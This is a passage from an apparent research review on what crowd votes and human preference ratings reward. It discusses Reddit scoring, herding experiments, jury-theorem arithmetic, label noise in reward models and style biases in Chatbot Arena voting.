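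The closest evidence comes from a neural network that predicts a Reddit comment's score from its text, its timing and the replies around it. *Conversation Modeling on Reddit using a Graph-Structured LSTM* (Zayats and Ostendorf, 2017) trained the network on about 4 million comments from the subreddits AskWomen, AskMen and Politics. *The anatomy of Reddit* (Medvedev, Lambiotte and Delvenne, 2018) reports that jokes and funny comments mostly scored higher than the model predicted, while controversial comments scored lower. Comments with high scores usually start long discussions, so a plausible interpretation is that people upvote jokes without replying. This supports the idea that jokes collect votes with little effort from readers, but it doesn't show whether they take votes away from other comments.

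*What Makes Programmers Laugh?* (2024) found that on the joke forum r/ProgrammerHumor, jokes that required knowledge of software engineering scored lower than jokes that didn't. This is a hint that posts gather more votes when they take less effort to understand, since more people can get the simpler joke. But the difference was small, and every post in the comparison was meant to be funny.

Horne, Adalı and Sikdar (2017), in *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions*, compared low-scoring comments with those in the top tenth across 11 subreddits. Relevance to the post was the only feature associated with higher scores in all 11. In communities built around expertise, high-scoring comments used less of the subreddit's stock vocabulary. Horne and colleagues suggest that the low-scoring comments there may have contained recycled memes and jokes, or old information.

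Their measure of relevance can't settle the question about humor, though. It compares the rarest words in a comment with those in the post, so a pun on the post's subject could count as highly relevant. They also found a different surface cue, the badges called flairs that some subreddits display beside certain users' names. Users with flairs often wrote the top comment in a thread despite being a small minority. This also held where users had chosen their own flairs.

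Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Language of Approval*, studied 11 million posts from 100 subreddits. They compared posts in the top quarter of their subreddit's monthly scores with low-scoring posts from the same subreddit and day, adjusting for the author's record and the time of posting. A post that was one standard deviation closer to a broad invitation to discuss, rather than a narrow request for help, had 43% higher odds of a high score, which would raise a 25% chance to about 32%. More readable text raised the odds by 40%, while casual status updates lowered them by about 6%.

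These results count against the idea that any low-effort post will do well. But readable posts are also quicker to judge, so Graham would have predicted the readability finding, which is also what anyone who values good writing would hope for. Goyal and colleagues did not measure humor and analysed only text, which leaves out much of what happens on meme subreddits. They also caution that a high score indicates approval but doesn't guarantee quality.

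If voters mainly rewarded obvious features such as length or a punchline, what they reward should be easy to write down. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tested how far this is possible in seven fields, including software, journalism, fiction and humor. They predicted people's choices using written criteria, applied by a language model, and programs that check the text. They then compared these predictions with those of a model trained directly on the texts and the outcomes. The trained model's advantage shows how much of a shared preference the written criteria and programs fail to capture.

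This advantage was largest for community votes and smallest for choices by expert editors and juries, and it tended to grow with the number of people judging. That is a problem for the simple complaint that crowds reward a few crude features anyone could list. It is less of a problem for the Fluff Principle itself, because people can judge a catchy title in a second without being able to explain what makes it catchy.

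Jokes may well have an advantage in some communities, and Reddit's shift towards images before 2013 fits the argument that posts gather more votes when they take less effort to judge. But there is little direct evidence that jokes displace substantive posts. There is much better evidence that low-effort votes are common than that they go mainly to jokes.

### Votes that attract votes

An early lead can help a post through its position on the page and through the visible score. Lee, Jin and Mimno (2016), in *Beyond Exchangeability*, built a model of voting on reviews and answers with a separate step for each. First, a user picks an answer to evaluate, with a probability proportional to

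(1 / (1 + rank))^τ

where the exponent τ describes how strongly users favour the top of the page. If τ is zero, every position is equally likely. The user then upvotes the answer with probability

P(upvote) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q + λr + μs + νu)))

Here *q* is the answer's underlying quality, *r* and *s* are the shares of its earlier votes that were positive and negative, and *u* is the answer's length relative to the other answers. The other letters are weights the researchers estimated from the data. Suppose λ is 2, μ is −2, and quality and length are neutral. An answer whose earlier votes were evenly split has a 50% chance of getting a positive next vote. If 80% of its earlier votes were positive, the chance rises to 77%, even though its quality is the same.

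Lee and colleagues fitted the model to Amazon reviews and 82 Stack Exchange forums, and it predicted votes significantly better, especially when an answer was new. But an answer may also get a run of upvotes because it is good, and this is hard to rule out with data from ordinary voting. Experiments can rule it out by giving items an early lead at random or by restarting the same items with no votes.

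Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran an experiment in 2006 known as Music Lab. *GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) describes its design, which used eight copies of an online music market that listed songs by earlier downloads, plus one that listed them in random order to measure what people liked without that influence. The songs that people liked most rarely ended up at the bottom and the ones they liked least rarely stayed at the top, but beyond that, nobody could have predicted a song's place from how much people liked it. If quality alone had determined success, all eight copies would have produced much the same ranking.

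In 2013, Muchnik and colleagues tested the effect of a single vote on a small social news site. According to *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016), one artificial upvote in that test significantly increased a comment's final score, while one downvote had little effect. The site listed comments by recency, so the extra upvote could not move a comment up the page. Its effect most likely came from people seeing the higher score.

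Glenski and Weninger ran their own version on Reddit, where votes affect the order of posts and comments. Over several months in 2013 and 2014, a program randomly gave new posts an upvote, a downvote or no vote, and checked their scores four days later. A separate program did the same for comments. The experiment covered 93,019 posts and more than 96,000 comments, and the researchers subtracted their own vote before comparing the averages.

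| | After one random upvote | After one random downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Final score of posts | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Final score of comments | No significant change | 37% lower |

An upvoted post was also about 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. Glenski and Weninger attribute the rise mostly to visibility, since a higher score puts a post in front of more people and most votes on Reddit are upvotes. The large drop for comments may have a similar cause. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments by default, so in a long thread a single downvote could hide a new comment.

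A few very popular items had a large influence on these averages. Most posts finished with a score of 2 or less, and most comments never got any votes. Other statistical tests in the same paper showed slightly higher scores for upvoted comments, so the difference between posts and comments is less certain than the table suggests. The general finding that an early vote can change the outcome is better supported, because chance alone decided which items got one.

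Adding viewers doesn't by itself remove the advantage of a higher position. In the browser logs described earlier, people were about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth. If two equally good posts stay in those positions, the top one might have 40 votes when the other has 10. With ten times as many viewers, the counts would be 400 and 100, and the larger numbers would make the false difference in quality look more convincing.

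### How well scores match what people like

How much herding matters depends on whether good posts still end up on top. Medvedev and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Stoddard, who tracked votes on posts from five subreddits and Hacker News and estimated each post's quality with a statistical model. The estimates were correlated with the final scores, though some posts of similar quality ended up with quite different scores. Medvedev and colleagues also cite Gilbert's finding that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the site's most popular links the first time someone submitted them.

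Glenski and colleagues point out a problem with Stoddard's approach. Without an independent measure of quality, it isn't clear how well the model has to fit before one can say that scores reflect what people like. They collected such a measure with an online game, GuessTheKarma. Players saw two images from the same subreddit with their titles but without their scores, and said which they preferred. They also guessed which had done better on Reddit, a question included mainly to make the game fun. The game chose the pairs and put each image on the left or right at random. About 50 people judged each of 400 pairs.

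The image with the higher Reddit score was also the majority's favourite in 68% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The match rose to nearly 90% when one image was in the top 5% of its subreddit and the other in the bottom half, but score differences among images in the top quarter barely helped predict the majority's favourite. A small gap in score between two successful posts may therefore not show which one people prefer.

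The mismatches may also have causes other than herding. Many pairs had no clear favourite, and if players split 26 to 24, the majority could easily have gone the other way by chance. The scores matched the majority in about 60% of the pairs on which players agreed least and 75% of those on which they agreed most. Many players also came from a subreddit about games and saw the pictures months or years after they were first posted, so their tastes may have differed from those of the original voters.

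The match was worse for larger subreddits, which is one of the few direct links between size and ranking quality. Glenski and colleagues suggest that a post that misses out on early votes gets buried in a large subreddit, whereas people will probably still see it in a small one. The link is tentative and needs more study, because the data covered only eight subreddits. The larger ones also covered broader subjects, so size may not be the cause. Differences in the effort of judging are unlikely to explain the result, because players compared images with images, which take about equally little effort.

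### Raters who judge blind

The game resembles how companies collect preference data, since hired raters usually don't see earlier votes either. If the company also randomizes which answer appears first, ordinary herding can't occur.

Even when raters can't see each other's votes, quality control can bring back a weaker form of this influence. If a company rewards raters for agreeing with one another, each rater has a reason to guess what the others will say. Glenski and colleagues note that in games that award points for matching answers, players score better if they ignore details that others will probably miss. A rater who spots a subtle error in a chatbot's answer could have the same reason to ignore it. Raters would then converge on whatever is easiest to see.

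Reading carefully takes just as long on a rating platform as on a forum. Pay can compensate for that time, but a rater who earns a fixed amount per comparison makes more per hour by skimming. Fatigue may also lead raters to skim. In their year of browser logs, Glenski and colleagues found signs of fatigue within the sessions of the people most likely to vote.

Skimming favours short posts on a forum, but it could favour long answers when hired raters compare two. Forum readers who don't finish an essay usually leave without voting on it, so quick reads get more votes. A hired rater has to choose an answer even without reading both in full, and may pick the one that looks more thorough. The results from Stack Exchange suggest that when people don't read everything, the answer that takes up more of the page can benefit. Length also affects votes on chatbot answers.

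Suppose that 100 raters compare a short, correct answer with a long one that contains a mistake. Of those who read both carefully, 70% choose the short one, but 75% of those who skim choose the long one. With 60 careful raters and 40 skimmers, the short answer wins 52 votes to 48. With 40 careful raters and 60 skimmers, it loses 43 to 57. With 1,000 raters in the second mix, the long answer would win 570 to 430, and hiding the vote count from them would not change the result.

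## When does adding raters help, and when does it entrench an error?

Whether a bigger pool gives better verdicts depends on how often its members are right and whether they tend to make the same mistakes. The Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about this in 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives in modern form. It concerns voters choosing between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of each other, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

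If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to about 25% and 2%.

When voters are not equally good, adding raters who do better than a coin flip can still make the majority less accurate. Three raters who are each right 90% of the time have a majority that is right 97% of the time. If two raters who are right 60% of the time join them, the figure drops to 94%, because the newcomers sometimes side with one mistaken rater and outvote the other two.

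The theorem also assumes that one option is correct. That is usually a fair assumption when one chatbot answer contains a factual error, but two drafts of a birthday message may differ only in matters of taste.

### A pool of careful and casual raters

This example covers only comparisons in which the longer answer is worse, perhaps because it adds a false claim to a correct reply. Careful raters choose the better answer 90% of the time. Casual raters tend to favor longer answers and choose the better one only 40% of the time. If 70% of the pool is casual, a randomly drawn rater chooses the better answer with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. In the table, a majority of randomly drawn raters decides each comparison.

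| Casual share of the pool | One vote is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 85% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 55% | 63% | 84% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 45% | 37% | 16% |

Adding raters makes the majority verdict more likely to be right if casual raters make up less than 80% of the pool, and more likely to be wrong if they make up more. At 80%, the majority does no better than a coin flip, however many raters there are. With 1,001 raters, the majority is right over 99.9% of the time in the pool that is 70% casual and less than 0.1% of the time in the pool that is 90% casual.

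A change in the pool's make-up can also cancel the benefit of adding raters. A panel of 11 from the half-casual pool is right 85% of the time. If the panel grows to 101 while the casual share rises to 70%, it is right 84% of the time, so someone who tracked only accuracy would see almost no change.

These results depend on the casual raters' errors leaning in one direction. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which proposes a way to learn from ordinary chatbot users' votes, assumes that casual users may in effect vote at random. If the casual raters in the 90% pool did that, a single vote would be right 54% of the time and a majority vote of 101 raters would be right 79% of the time, instead of 16%. Random votes increase the number of raters needed to find the right answer, but adding raters still makes the majority more likely to be right.

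Real voters' errors probably tend in the same direction, since Burghardt and colleagues could partly predict Stack Exchange votes from surface cues, which would be impossible if the votes were random.

Preference datasets often have no majority vote on individual comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes one label per comparison as typical of RLHF. The arithmetic still applies, because a reward model combines votes on many similar pairs. If 55% of the votes on such pairs go to the short, correct answer, the fitted gap in strength tends towards 0.2 in its favour, and if only 45% do, the gap tends towards 0.2 in favour of the long answer.

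### Random slips and shared mistakes

People often choose differently when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If a rater picks their usual favourite with probability *p*, the two choices match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 68% when *p* is 0.8. Errors of that size average out quickly, since a majority of 11 such judgments would choose the favourite about 99% of the time. The sample was small, though, and the rate could differ for tasks other than judging how a chatbot uses its memory of the user.

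Shared mistakes don't average out, and they can occur even if no rater knows how the others voted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that secret ballots stop voters from influencing each other but don't make their votes independent, because voters often see the same evidence, use the same concepts or work under the same conditions. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is normal in courtrooms and many expert panels. For chatbot raters, the shared evidence is the pair of answers on the screen, and a fluent, confident mistake in one of them can mislead thousands of raters.

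A pool can have good average accuracy and still give less accurate majority votes when more raters are added. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of comparisons, and casual raters choose correctly in 80% of those. In the pool that is 90% casual, an individual vote is right about 70% of the time on average across all comparisons. A majority of 11 is right about 80% of the time, but a majority of 101 is right only about 75% of the time, and a very large majority about 70%. When the longer answer is better, a panel of 11 already corrects nearly all the random errors. When the longer answer is worse, a larger panel is less likely to get the right answer by chance.

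Statisticians measure the loss from correlated votes with an effective sample size, which is the number of independent votes whose average would be as precise as the average of the actual votes. For *n* votes with an average correlation of ρ between them, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

In the example, ρ is about 0.13. Eleven votes are then equivalent to 4.8 independent ones, and 101 votes to 7.2. Adding more votes can never raise this above 1/ρ, or about 7.7.

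The same loss occurs when each rater judges many items, since a strict rater tends to be strict on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, examined a dataset of social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. They simulated one model that matched the raters and another with 30% of its responses randomly altered, then checked how many ratings it took to tell the two apart. When the simulation ignored who had rated what, 500 ratings were enough on seven of eight measures. When it kept each batch's raters together, three of those seven needed 1,000 ratings and four needed 2,500. A dataset's total number of labels can therefore overstate how much information it contains.

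Public chatbot votes also show signs of dependence. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. The results of the 2023–24 votes varied 1.71 times as much as independent votes would, and those of a smaller 2025 release varied 1.13 times as much. If dependence between votes explains all the excess variation, 100 votes carried as much information as about 58 independent ones in the older data and 88 in the newer.

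Some of the excess may instead arise because the Bradley-Terry formula fits poorly. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, whereas the two models' results against other models implied 60.3%. More votes would give a more precise estimate of that mismatch, but the formula still couldn't reproduce it because it gives each model a single strength.

### When raters want different things

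Raters may also disagree without anyone making a mistake, because they have different goals. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, income or mood, or the instructions they followed. The reward model has to give each answer one score, so it must combine the preferences of people in different circumstances.

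Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers. For *m* answers, apart from a rescaling that doesn't affect the order, it is

BC(*a*) = (1 / (*m* − 1)) × the sum of P(*a* beats *b*) over every other answer *b*

The proof assumes unlimited data, equal sampling of all pairs and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

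Suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters think A is the best answer, so it beats each of the others head to head. But B has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to C. A Bradley-Terry model fit to these votes puts B's strength about 0.3 above A's, so it predicts that B will beat A about 58% of the time, when B actually does so only 40% of the time. Adding more raters with the same mix of preferences would not correct the prediction.

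The result also depends on which answers the developer includes. Without C, A would win 60 to 40. Raters who prefer A could also make A win by falsely ranking B last, which would cut B's Borda count to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

A developer who wanted a widely acceptable answer might prefer B, because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last. But developers who use the standard method may not realize they have chosen this voting rule.

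Votes also don't measure how much each person gains or loses. In an example from the same paper, a college-admissions chatbot learns from its customers whether to mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers are wealthy and find the information a slight nuisance, so each loses 1 unit of benefit, while each of the other 20% gains 10 units. Mentioning the grant gives an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but it loses the vote 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

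They also show that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, then under mild assumptions the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average benefit. Moods and momentary slips may nearly meet this condition, but the Pell Grant example does not, because the disagreement there depends on what the answer contains.

The researchers showed the effect in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters judged half of its comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and a standard reward model isn't told which standard was used. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful behaviour, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness half preferred the harmful answer 4% of the time, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. One trained only on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time and judged helpfulness correctly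 73% of the time. A model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time and judged helpfulness correctly 68% of the time. Despite having more data, it was far worse than the harmlessness model at avoiding harmful answers and somewhat worse than the helpfulness model at judging helpfulness.

### More labels per item, or more items?

A budget of 12,000 labels can cover 12,000 examples once or 4,000 examples three times, a choice that *Clean or Annotate* (2021) tested experimentally. If raters are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. Labeling each example three times therefore roughly halves the error rate but covers only a third as many examples.

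For training data, older research tends to favour single labels. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) concluded that it is better to label many examples once than a few examples several times, provided the workers are good enough and examples are cheap compared with labels. A second label on a pair mainly helps correct that pair. Labelling a new pair instead gives the model new information, and training averages out random errors across similar pairs.

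*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice.

More recent work on testing models often recommends more raters per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even 5 to 10 responses per item were too few to compare two models reliably on many common measures. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings using distributions fitted to five real datasets. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, and the smallest sufficient budget almost always used more than 10 ratings per item.

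The choice of measure explains much of the apparent conflict. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of this research, Korn and Welty (2026) advise rating more items to check whether a model matches the majority's verdict, and collecting more ratings per item to capture the range of opinion. In the toxicity simulation described earlier, the smallest sufficient budget for majority accuracy used one rating per item, even after the researchers allowed for shared raters. A measure that compared full distributions of ratings worked best with 10 ratings per item.

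The number of raters needed can also depend on what the model is meant to learn. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained language models on a dataset in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from another. About 10 judgments per item gave most of the improvement in predicting how people's answers would divide, but the models needed 20 to 50 to learn which items people disagreed about. Most of these studies used toxicity ratings or other fixed categories, so the exact numbers may not apply to choices between two chatbot answers.

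Extra raters also raise agreement less when they follow different conventions. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) reports simulations of image labelling in which agreement rose steeply with the first few raters but little after six to eight. Mixing two groups with different labelling conventions lowered agreement even when the total number of raters stayed the same. The simulations separate the effect of a pool's size from that of its make-up, but high agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a group can share a bad convention.

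### How much error can a reward model absorb?

Reward models can tolerate a lot of random error in their labels, at least as measured by accuracy, the usual metric. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected answers in some of the comparisons. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller of two models was still more than 61% accurate when 30% of the labels were swapped, and its accuracy fell to chance only at 50%.

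This is expected, because random swaps leave the better answer ahead until half the labels are wrong. But the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank sooner, halving for the smaller model when 16% of labels were swapped and for the larger one at 33%. The correlation between score and answer length also rose from 0.16 to 0.39 when half the labels were swapped. Random rater errors can therefore make a reward model rely more on a surface cue.

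Wu also used the models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers. With half the labels swapped, the chosen answers scored no better than random picks on a reward model trained on the original labels. But the scores from the model trained on the half-swapped labels kept rising as it chose from more candidates, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the selection was working.

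Errors on close comparisons did more harm than errors on clear ones. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps reversed about 40% of the smaller model's preferences, nearly as many as swapping half of all labels at random. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps reversed 23%. Real errors probably cluster on close comparisons. *CleanRM* (2026) argues that error rates differ from one comparison to the next, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Tests that swap labels uniformly at random therefore probably understate the harm from real errors.

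The last of these papers estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noise, but this does not mean that 39% are mistakes.

Preferences are partly subjective, so some of the apparent noise may be real disagreement between people who want different things. Wu's 50 participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested errors in graded labels, which record how much better one answer is. Replacing half the labels with arbitrary ones lowered average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 84% to 76%. This is milder than swapping half the labels, because an arbitrary label is sometimes right by chance. Shifting the labels systematically had little effect, and accuracy stayed between 81% and 85%. A shift in how raters use a scale can leave the order of the answers mostly intact, so this result is consistent with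 the warning about shared biases such as a preference for length, which reverses the order whenever the longer answer is worse.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provides the most direct test of adding more data. Adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a small starting set gave almost no improvement. After the developers had filtered and corrected the data, a model trained on 290,000 pairs beat the previous best open reward model, which was much larger. Fewer than 20 trained people did the human labelling, over about nine months. They worked only on the early stages, and the largest gains came in a later one, so careful human labelling can't explain all of the improvement. The experiment also doesn't show whether the unchecked pairs failed to help because of random errors, shared biases or conflicting goals.

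## What do open public votes on chatbot answers reward?

Chatbot Arena is the closest thing to a community that votes on chatbot answers. Anyone can vote, voters are unpaid, and their votes determine a widely watched chatbot ranking. Its operators have published many of the votes, so researchers can check whether voters share a bias that more votes would not correct, such as a preference for long answers.

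### From four buttons to a ranking

Voting on Arena works much as it does on the French site compar:IA. A visitor enters a prompt and sees two unlabelled answers from models that the site chooses. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) describe Arena's four buttons in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, it's a tie, or both are bad.

Because the votes are blind, voters can't favor whichever model is ahead, seek out a favorite or avoid one they dislike. They choose the topic and know what they wanted from the answer, unlike hired raters who judge other people's prompts.

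The site uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into scores on the scale of chess ratings. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a gap of 100 points means the stronger model should win about 64% of the time. When Chen and colleagues compute such ratings, they count both ties and "both are bad" votes as half a win for each model. Such scores show which models people prefer, but not how often people find any answer acceptable.

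A public log that ends in August 2024 contains about 1.8 million votes. Arena, as the site is now called, reported a total of more than 5 million in February 2026. The site now has ten rankings, covering text, web development, images, video and other tasks. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, explains that the ranking code is public and that the company releases a fraction of the data.

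### Separating style from substance

In 2024 the ranking had some puzzling results. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI, did very well, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience with them suggested. Li and colleagues suspected that voters were responding to how the answers looked. They added four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, a method they called style control:

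P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Each *z* measures how much the two answers differ in one feature: length, number of headers, number of bold phrases, or number of lists. Each γ is a weight that the program estimates from the votes, along with the models' strengths. For length, *z* is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so the same gap gives a larger *z* when the answers are short. A gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) gives 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520.

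Suppose two models, A and B, are equally strong, the weight on length is 1, and A always writes 300 words to B's 100. Then *z* is 0.5, and A wins about 62% of the votes. The ordinary formula would count those extra wins as strength and rate A about 87 points higher than B. With style control, the program can attribute them to length and rate the two models equally, if it has enough other comparisons to estimate the weight.

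Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, a small model from xAI, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

LMSYS (2024), the research organization that then ran the site, published these results on August 28, 2024, and newer models have since replaced the ones in that ranking. Arena still uses the method, publishing its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The company has also introduced "sentiment control", which applies the same idea to emotional tone.

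Style control doesn't show that voters are wrong to prefer long answers. Li and colleagues warn that length may correlate with quality, as when an answer to a reasoning problem is longer because it explains each step. Correcting for length can therefore penalize a model for explanations that voters valued. Without the correction, though, a model can get undeserved credit from voters who merely took length as a sign of effort. Ordinary votes can't distinguish these cases because nobody assigned the lengths at random, so Li and colleagues planned randomized trials.

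### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations give a better test because readers can check whether the cited page supports the claim. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes in a section of Chatbot Arena where the models could search the web. Voters tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations.

The researchers then used a language model to check about 800 conversations, comparing each cited page with the claim attached to it. In a Bradley-Terry model with extra terms, citations that supported their claims had a weight of 0.285, compared with 0.273 for irrelevant citations. Voters thus seem to have rewarded citations almost regardless of whether they were relevant.

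The finding about irrelevant citations is stronger evidence that voters reward surface cues than the finding about length, because it's hard to see what an irrelevant citation adds to an answer. But it's still a correlation, and answers with many irrelevant citations may also have had unmeasured merits. The study also relied on an AI system to read the cited pages and judge whether they were relevant.

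Voters rewarded length less when people wanted to look up a fact. Its weight was 0.156 for those prompts, compared with 0.334 across all prompts. Someone who asks for a date rarely needs a long answer, so this difference suggests that the preference for length partly reflects what people need. Fact lookups made up only about a fifth of the prompts, so longer answers could still do well in the overall ranking.

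Presentation also affects how clearly votes separate two models. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between versions of the same model were as one-sided as the Bradley-Terry formula would predict if the gap between them were 37% larger. Voters also called a tie in 44% of votes on these pairs, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Votes were more one-sided when the two answers had similar wording and formatting, and the link with similar meaning was weaker. Perhaps voters can concentrate on the few details that differ when answers look alike, while some may care more about layout and others about content when answers look different. The votes are also consistent with other explanations, such as lasting differences in taste between voters.

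### The same models, judged more harshly

In the forum studies, it was hard to tell whether the posts or the voters had changed. Chen and colleagues could avoid this problem because many of the models on Arena don't change. Some companies offer dated versions, such as gpt-4-0314, as fixed snapshots. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so anyone can run the same model later. If votes on the same two models differ a year later, the cause must be the voters, their prompts, or the site, including how it runs the models.

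The study covers 1,260,967 blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on 2,231 pairs of unchanged models. The researchers gave each pair its own baseline in their regression, so the arrival of better or worse models could not produce a trend. The share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024. The share rose in every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

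Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, so the figures for that year are the most precise.

| Votes on unchanged pairs, January to August 2024 | Average | Change per month |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | 17.2% | +1.91 points |
| One answer is better | 63.5% | −1.96 points |
| Tie | 19.3% | +0.05 points |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.5% | 0.00 points |

The last row covers only votes that picked a winner between models at least 20 rating points apart. Voters increasingly rejected both answers, but when they chose one, they chose the stronger model's answer as often in August as in January.

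Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher the later they arrived. To test whether a change in who votes could explain the harsher verdicts, the researchers followed individual voters using a code that the site derives from the network address. Among 24,508 voters active for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, although only 11,642 votes contributed to that estimate. Newcomers' first recorded votes were also harsher, by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived. On Reddit, by contrast, newcomers brought down the average length of comments while older members were writing more.

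Adjusting for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, in case people had started asking harder questions, barely changed the result. On easy English prompts, the share still rose by 1.30 points a month. But the log doesn't include the text of the prompts, so the researchers could not compare votes on identical questions. For a group of prompts marked in the log as frequently repeated, they got a similar estimate with a wide margin of error.

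Chen and colleagues think that better models raised people's standards. The average model of August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average model of May 2023, counting ties as half. Yet "both are bad" received 19.4% of all votes on the site at the start and 20.6% at the end. People's expectations apparently rose about as fast as the models improved.

There is less evidence for why the standard moved. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make a voter harsher in the next, so any adjustment must happen more slowly. The quality of the models on the site also rose in almost a straight line, so its effect is impossible to separate from that of anything else that grew during those months. Voters may instead have kept the same standards but become better at spotting mistakes.

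### Did more voters mean worse votes?

People cast about 13,000 votes a month on unchanged pairs from May to December 2023, and about 155,000 a month in 2024. Votes rose partly because there were more such models to compare, but the site was also at its busiest. If this growth had brought in many people who clicked without reading, the stronger model's share of decisive votes should have moved towards 50%.

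The data are precise enough to rule out a large change of this kind. If one in five decisive votes had turned into a coin flip during 2024, the stronger model's share would have fallen 3.3 points, from 66.5% to 63.2%. The study's 95% interval allows for a change of at most 1.9 points in either direction. Arena's newcomers were also harder to please than earlier voters, whereas the complaint about growth would lead one to expect newcomers who are easy to please.

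This is limited evidence against the idea that voters become less discerning as a voting site grows. The stronger model's share fell in 2023, at one point to 9.4 points below its May level, and from December onwards it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. The fall is hard to interpret because there were few votes and few models in those early months, and careless voting remains a possible cause.

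The growing use of "both are bad" might also hide some decline in how carefully people vote. Voters who once guessed between two poor answers may now reject both, which would remove random guesses from the decisive votes and raise the stronger model's share. A small increase in careless voting elsewhere could cancel out that rise.

A more basic problem is that Chen and colleagues classify a model as "stronger" if it wins more of these same votes. Suppose one model gives long answers with mistakes, another gives short, correct ones, and two-thirds of voters prefer the long answers in both January and August. The first model would count as stronger, with a stable share of 67%. The study's result shows that voters' preferences between the models hardly changed in 2024, but it would be the same whether voters preferred accuracy or bullet points. The log has no answer text, and Chen and colleagues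 used answer length only to check their main result, not to test whether voters came to rely on length more.

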